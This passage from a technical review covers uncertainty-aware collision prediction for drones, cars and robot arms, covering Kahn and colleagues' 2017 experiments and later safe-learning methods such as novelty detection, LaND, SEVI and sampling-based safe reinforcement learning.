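| 1 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

With $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 1$, the wider spread cuts the speed from 0.91 to 0.27 metres per second, and a crash at the lower speed has about a twelfth of the energy. With $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 0$, the spread has no effect, and the robot flies at 1.09 metres per second in both cases.

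The real planner has more options than this, because $\tilde P$ differs between candidates. The drone covers less ground in a slow sequence, so it is less likely to reach the pillar before the sequence ends. If a sequence that veers to one side is familiar and safe, the drone can turn without slowing down.

In the simplified example, the best speed never falls to zero, and even at $\tilde P = 1$ the drone moves forward at about 0.15 metres per second. If the unfamiliar object turns out to be solid, the drone bumps into it gently and gains a labelled example of the kind it lacked. Daftry and colleagues' alarm needed a threshold and a hand-designed escape manoeuvre, whereas here the slowdown follows from the cost function, although somebody still has to choose $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{COLL}}$.

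### The simulated quadrotor

In simulation, the drone had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a single cylinder with a radius of 20 centimetres. Each run had 20 training iterations of 20 rollouts, and Kahn and colleagues repeated every setting with five random seeds.

With $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 0$, the drone ended close to its target speed but had fast collisions while learning. Higher values of $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ led to fewer and slower collisions, but the drone took longer to learn the task, and at the highest settings it never reached the best performance.

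Any change that makes a drone fly slowly will soften its crashes, so this result alone does not show that the uncertainty estimate is any good. Kahn and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In one, they replaced the uncertainty term with a constant, so the planner treated every scene as equally uncertain. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make the drone safer and made it worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but its performance dropped sharply.

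Adding 100 to $f$ failed because it pushes $\tilde P$ to practically 1 for every candidate, unless $f$ is itself near $-100$. The planner then has no basis for choosing a free path over one that runs into the cylinder, and can only slow down. Adding 10 did not help either, which is more surprising. One possible reason is that training drives $f$ to very large negative values in scenes that look safe, so the probability stays close to zero even after the addition.

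The other control left out uncertainty and raised the collision cost, $\lambda_{\text{COLL}}$. This did not reduce collisions. The cost multiplies the predicted probability, so it has little effect when the network wrongly predicts a probability near zero. In the simplified example above, with a predicted probability of 0.001, raising $\lambda_{\text{COLL}}$ from 10 to 100 lowers the best speed only from 1.58 to 1.45 metres per second.

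The controls are good evidence that the spread distinguishes risky situations from safe ones rather than just slowing the drone everywhere. The comparison with a constant could be more complete, though, because the behaviour changed somewhere between 10 and 100 and Kahn and colleagues discuss no value in that range. A constant of 20 or 40 might have given a better compromise.

### The real drone

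For the hardware test, Kahn and colleagues used a Parrot Bebop 2, a small commercial quadrotor that sent camera images to a laptop and received velocity commands in return. It had to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 metres per second. A human pilot first recorded six demonstrations, four successful flights and two crashes, and every run of the experiment started from these six. Training then took five iterations, each with five rollouts from four starting positions. They ran the experiment five times with $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 0$ and five times with $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 2$.

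To protect the drone, the pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the algorithm recorded each intervention as a collision. The crash counts therefore depend partly on the pilot's judgement.

In one example run with uncertainty, the drone flew slowly at first and avoided the obstacle. In the next iteration it flew faster and hit the obstacle, and in the one after that it avoided it at high speed. Across all runs, the version with uncertainty had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones. It also took longer to approach the target speed and had not reached it by the end.

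The result with the real drone is harder to interpret than the simulation result because Kahn and colleagues did not repeat the constant-penalty control in those flights. Some of the gain in safety may simply come from flying more slowly.

One of two explanations Kahn and colleagues suggest for the slow finish is that the method only picks the candidate that scores best under its current predictions. Because it doesn't actively look for better strategies, it can get stuck in a poor local optimum. A drone that always approaches the obstacle slowly gathers data only on slow approaches, so the spread in its predictions for fast ones stays large and the planner keeps rejecting them. They propose adding exploration that is optimistic but still cautious.

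The other explanation is that the uncertainty estimates were too high, in which case, they write, the robot will be "perpetually scared". Dropout could contribute to this, since Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that its spread does not shrink when the same data are repeated. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

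### The car

The last experiment used a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with a webcam that supplied 32-by-18-pixel images. The car had to drive at 1.2 metres per second in any direction without hitting an obstacle or the side walls. Its planner chose among 49 curved paths at various speeds. This time there were no demonstrations and no pilot. The car could crash at full speed, and switches on its front registered the impact. Each rollout ended after a collision or after five seconds, and ten iterations totalled about 15 minutes of driving.

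With $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 1$, the car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 metres per second than with $\lambda_{\text{STD}} = 0$, and it drove about as fast. The uncertainty estimate did not change the overall crash rate. After learning from raw images for a quarter of an hour, both versions completed almost 70% of their rollouts without a collision.

The 13% reduction in fast crashes is weak evidence because it comes from only two runs per setting. If the version without uncertainty had 100 fast crashes over its two runs, the version with uncertainty had 87, and all crashes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Crashes within a run are not independent because they come from the same networks, so the true figure is probably higher.

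### What the experiments left untested

All three scenes were simple, and none of the experiments moved a trained robot to new surroundings. The uncertainty came from having little data early in training. That is a real danger, but the method is also meant to handle a robot that has learned one corridor and then turns into another. PLATO's switch between canyon and forest was a harder test in this respect, though only in simulation.

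Kahn and colleagues also did not test the ensemble and dropout separately, so their results do not show whether both are necessary. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues later compared the two in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018), using data from a real car in an unfamiliar building. The ensemble averted more crashes than a form of dropout did.

They also did not measure calibration, the extent to which predicted probabilities match the frequency of actual collisions. The cautious estimate $\tilde P$ is deliberately too high, so it should not match that frequency. But one could compare the networks' average prediction with the actual collision frequency, then check whether the errors are larger where the spread is larger. Without such a check, a user has to find $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ by trial and error on the robot, and a value that works in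 one room may be too low in the next.

Other work shares this gap. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) write in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* that calibration checks remain uncommon for motion planners that are steering a robot.

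## Later tests of the uncertainty estimates and later safe learning methods

The 2017 method protects a robot only if its networks' predictions differ from one another where they are wrong. Kahn and colleagues expected bootstrapping to produce high uncertainty in new surroundings, but they tested their robots only in the scenes used for training. Groups at MIT and Berkeley soon examined that expectation more closely.

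### An alarm for unfamiliar images

Five months after the Berkeley paper, Richter and Roy warned in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017) that ensembles, bootstrapping and dropout may give inaccurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. The networks in an ensemble share a design and most of their training examples, so they can all extrapolate to the same wrong answer.

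Richter and Roy therefore added a separate novelty detector to their robot's collision predictor. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on corridors rebuilds corridors well and forests badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image marks the scene as new. When a scene was marked as new, the robot ignored the collision predictor and reverted to a safe built-in behaviour. In familiar kinds of surroundings, it drove 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone.

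The safe behaviour also let the robot collect data in new places. Richter's MIT thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes a labelling technique that needs no human annotator. The robot could start with no training and gradually learn to drive quickly through more kinds of places.

Kahn and colleagues objected to alarms that learn from examples of failure and to hand-designed emergency manoeuvres. An autoencoder avoids the first problem because it measures only how far an image is from the training data. The second problem remains because the robot still needs a behaviour that is safe in places nobody has anticipated. The Berkeley method's own fallback, slowing down, is not safe everywhere either.

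### Moving obstacles

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, made this point when they adapted the Berkeley method to a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a pedestrian. Slowing down or stopping can be dangerous on a motorway, or near someone who is trying to cause a collision. They removed the link between uncertainty and speed, and had the planner choose among 11 headings by minimising

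$$\lambda_v \operatorname{Var}(P) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[P] + \lambda_g\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $P$ is the predicted collision probability and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. The vehicle steered away from uncertain directions instead of braking.

Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout on, made the predictions from the pedestrian's measured position, velocity and size, without camera images. Lütjens and colleagues calculated the variance of the predicted probabilities, whereas Kahn and colleagues had deliberately measured the spread before applying the logistic function.

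The vehicle trained on clean measurements and was tested on altered ones. The table gives the variance summed over all 11 headings and compares the vehicle's number of collisions with that of a vehicle trained without the uncertainty term.

| Measurements at test time | Summed variance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
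| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so the sum can reach only about 2.75. When the pedestrian's position was hidden, the predictions for most headings were therefore close to an even split between "crash" and "no crash", which is reasonable given the missing information. But high variance did not always make the vehicle safer. When observations were missing, the variance was five times its training level, yet the number of collisions hardly changed. The vehicle did reach its goal sooner than the one without the uncertainty term.

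The estimate also failed in the situation that had motivated the work. Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle with pedestrians who moved aside to avoid it, then tested it with pedestrians who did not. The uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that the new pedestrians' movements resembled those in training, because pedestrians who move aside also walk in straight lines when they are far away. If the second explanation is right, a better ensemble would not have solved the problem, because networks trained on the old behaviour would agree on the wrong prediction when given familiar measurements.

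The study had more success in overcoming the local optima that Kahn and colleagues had suspected in their drone experiment. Lütjens and colleagues raised $\lambda_v$ steadily during training, from −50,000 to 200. A negative value rewards uncertainty, so the vehicle at first favored actions whose results it could not predict. When an obstacle close to the start blocked the way to the goal, training with a constant penalty got stuck at a policy that crashed in 80% of runs. The increasing penalty produced a better policy on average over five training sessions. When the obstacle was further away, both training methods ended with almost no collisions.

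This schedule reverses the caution of the 2017 method. The largest possible penalty for an expected crash was 25, and at the start of training the vehicle received an equal bonus for a standard deviation of about two percentage points. It therefore had little reason to avoid crashes when it was least experienced. Crashes do no damage in a simulator, but on a real drone they would cause the damage that the Berkeley method was meant to prevent.

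### Translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones

McAllister and colleagues, including Kahn and Levine, looked for an uncertainty estimate that would respond only to the kinds of novelty that matter. A robot trained under white ceilings can drive well under black ones, but a novelty detector may flag every frame. However, the robot should be cautious about an unfamiliar object in its path.

The method uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The robot samples several codes and decodes each into an image. Because the autoencoder has learned to produce only images like those in the training set, it redraws a corridor with a strange floor as several versions of a corridor with a familiar floor. The robot then runs the collision predictor on every version. The predictions agree if the versions differ only in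 colour, but diverge if an unknown object appears as a box in one version and open floor in another. When they diverge, the robot treats the scene as risky.

The translation depends on the encoder, which was trained only on familiar images and may encode new ones incorrectly. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no guarantee.

They tested the idea on recordings from a real radio-controlled car, training on 53,018 short stretches of driving in one building and testing on 29,138 in another. For each stretch, the networks predicted the time to a collision. The system requested human help if the predicted time, minus a multiple of its standard deviation, fell below two seconds. A larger multiple averts more crashes but reduces the share of time the car drives itself. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drives itself for 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

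| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Dropout with translation | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with translation | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

The plain ensemble did much better than a single network, especially when the car rarely asked for help. This supports the 2017 expectation that disagreement between networks is informative in a new building, although the ensemble still missed about a third of the crashes at 90% autonomy. Translation helped dropout considerably at the lower levels of autonomy. It improved the ensemble by less than two percentage points at best, and made it slightly worse at 90% autonomy.

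The novelty detector did worse than chance, since a car that asked for help at random half the time would avert about half of its crashes. The test is somewhat unfair to Richter and Roy because it required the detector to pick out dangerous moments within an unfamiliar building, which is not its purpose. Their robot would have treated the whole building as new and driven through it cautiously. A more serious problem is that the detector's scores for the two buildings overlapped too much to distinguish new images from familiar ones reliably.

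All these figures come from recordings, and McAllister and colleagues assumed that human help always prevents a crash. They did not show how a car would behave if it used the estimates to choose its own route.

### Collision prediction without the uncertainty term

The Berkeley group's next navigation system, described in *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), dropped the uncertainty estimate. It kept the network that predicts collisions from images and planned actions, but the researchers drove a radio-controlled car at a fixed speed and let it crash. The car detected each collision with onboard sensors, reversed automatically and carried on. A person had to step in only when it flipped over, about once every 30 minutes.

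The network now used the last four camera images and output a separate collision probability for each of the next 12 steps (3.6 metres of driving). In simulation, the researchers compared this with a network that predicted the total future reward, as many reinforcement learning methods do. At a fixed speed, the reward depended only on whether the car crashed, so both networks learned from the same events. The collision network still learned faster and drove better, probably because it had a label for every step rather than one total reward.

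After four hours of training in a university building with tight turns and glass walls, the real car travelled an average of 52.4 metres between crashes. A random policy averaged 3.4 metres, and double Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, averaged 7.2 metres after training on the same data. The Berkeley system's median was 29.3 metres, lower than its average because a few runs were very long, the longest being 197 metres.

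At 1.2 metres per second, a car that travels 52.4 metres between crashes will crash about every 44 seconds. A small, sturdy car can survive that, so the result shows how much a robot can learn from collisions when they do little damage. It does not show that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary, because a drone cannot survive crashing that often.

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) removed the need for collisions in training by having the robot learn from human takeovers. A person followed a wheeled robot along pavements and took control whenever it was about to hit something or drive into the street or a driveway. The network learned to predict which actions would lead to a takeover, and the planner avoided them. The 2017 drone experiment had already recorded the pilot's interventions as collisions, but LaND used interventions as its only training signal. The robot therefore also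 learned to avoid places it should not enter even when they contained no obstacle.

On 2.3 kilometres of pavement that was not in the training data, LaND travelled an average of 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 metres for a network trained to imitate the recorded driving. On another stretch, LaND improved from 101.2 to 218.3 metres after further training on data from that stretch, so the gain may not carry over to other streets.

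This safety requires constant human attention. The training data contain 1,926 takeovers in 17.4 kilometres, or one every nine metres, though weaker comparison methods were driving part of the way. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine suggest that the robot could use an uncertainty estimate to decide when to ask for supervision, which would be a new use for the 2017 idea. They also list their own 2017 method, along with Richter and Roy's, among those that assume access to a safe controller. That fits the drone flights, in which a pilot prevented crashes, but Kahn and colleagues had originally said that one advantage of the method was that it did not need a hand-designed safety controller.

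### Handing control to a recovery policy

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide when a robot arm should stop what it is doing and recover. Before each action, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk of a future safety violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over until the arm's normal actions pass the test again.

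The critic needs neither an ensemble nor dropout, because a single run outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The predicted risk is $L(m)$, with the same logistic function as in the collision predictor, and the uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

A large $\nu$ means strong evidence for the estimate. Training penalises large values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$ when the prediction is wrong. Suppose $m=-2$, which gives a predicted risk of 12%, with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$. If $\nu=5$, the uncertainty is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.45 that Shithil and Liu used on their real robot, so the action goes ahead. If $\nu=0.5$, the uncertainty is 1.0 and the recovery policy takes over, although the predicted risk is the same.

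They compared this "evidential" estimate with dropout and an ensemble on a robot arm that uses two cameras to plug in a USB connector. The changed conditions included extra objects and different cable layouts. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe runs a method flags and the share of safe runs it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted and actual frequencies.

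| Estimate | Balanced accuracy, familiar | Balanced accuracy, changed | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, changed | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 8.2 ms |
| Evidential | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.6 ms |

The ensemble was more accurate than dropout but worse calibrated, and calibration matters when setting a threshold. The difference in speed matters less here because the arm chooses an action only every 100 milliseconds. Even the evidential critic flagged only 57% of unsafe runs under changed conditions, compared with 43% for the ensemble.

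Kahn and colleagues' objection to networks that output their own variance also applies to this design, because training does not ensure that $\nu$ is small for an image unlike any in the data. The evidence for the design is empirical. When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and then all of 200 runs from one failure-prone region, its uncertainty on separate runs from that region fell with each increase in data.

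They then let the arm learn the task in three sessions of three hours each. When predicted risk alone triggered recovery, the arm averaged 32 unsafe events per session and ended with a 66% success rate. Adding the uncertainty threshold cut the unsafe events to 15 and raised the success rate to 83%. Both versions used the same critic and recovery policy, so this hardware test isolates the effect of uncertainty better than the 2017 drone flights, where lower speed could explain part of the benefit. Shithil and Liu did not try ensembles or dropout as the trigger during learning, so the experiment does not show that the gain depends on the evidential estimate.

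SEVI brings back the threshold and the separate fallback that the 2017 method avoided. It learns its recovery policy from 200 demonstrations in which a person guided the arm away from near-failures. Setting the thresholds took another 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The method therefore needs a good deal of data on failures and near-failures before the arm starts to learn on its own.

### Constraints across sampled models

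Other recent methods learn a model of how the robot moves and use it to look for failures. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter in such a model, using an ensemble to determine where the model is reliable. The filter incurs the same penalty for entering an uncertain region as for a failure. As the robot collects data, the reliable region grows and the filter permits more actions. The 2017 method also gives the robot more freedom as its uncertainty falls, but it lets the robot enter unfamiliar regions slowly, while the 2026 filter treats them as forbidden. On two simulated tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart, the 2026 method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe learning methods.

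Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go further and prove a safety guarantee. Their method draws $M$ possible models of the robot's dynamics, $f^1,\dots,f^M$, and accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta \quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M.$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected safety cost over an episode, $d$ is the limit, and $\Delta$ is a margin for the difference between the closest sampled model and reality. If nine models predict a safe passage and the tenth predicts a crash that would break the limit, the policy is unacceptable. In the 2017 formula, the tenth prediction would raise the mean and the spread, but the robot could still go ahead if $\lambda_{\text{STD}}$ were low.

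The theorem states that, with high probability, every policy the robot uses during learning keeps the expected cost within the limit. It assumes Gaussian noise in the dynamics, a prior model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe under every model the prior allows. Without some prior knowledge of this kind, no first action could be certified as safe.

The proof works by drawing enough models for at least one to be close to the truth. If each sample has probability $p$ of being close enough, then a 95% chance of at least one success requires

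$$M\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $p=0.1$, $M$ is 29 samples. But $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If $p$ is 0.1 for one variable, it is one in a million for six, and $M$ rises to about three million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

The guarantee also applies to an average over episodes. If a crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten is acceptable. For a drone that cannot survive a single crash, the limit would have to be very low, and it might be hard to find a safe policy to start from.

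The method also addresses the drone's reluctance to try fast approaches. Each policy must be safe and must also pass through enough uncertain situations for the robot to learn something. This requirement has no effect when the best-scoring policy is already informative, and learning stops when no safe policy can meet it. The method is one way to achieve the both optimistic and cautious exploration that Kahn and colleagues had proposed.

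Vignola and colleagues ran a hardware test with a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so it was much higher for fast impacts than for slow ones, as with the 2017 penalty. The car started with a policy trained on earlier recordings. Over three training runs, it improved on that policy and stayed within the safety limit. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction had higher collision costs.

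The guarantee does not extend to the race car experiment because the theorem applies to Gaussian processes, and the car used an ensemble of neural networks. The car also relied on motion capture instead of a camera. Its uncertainty estimates concerned the car's motion, whereas the 2017 robots had to detect from images whether anything was in the way.
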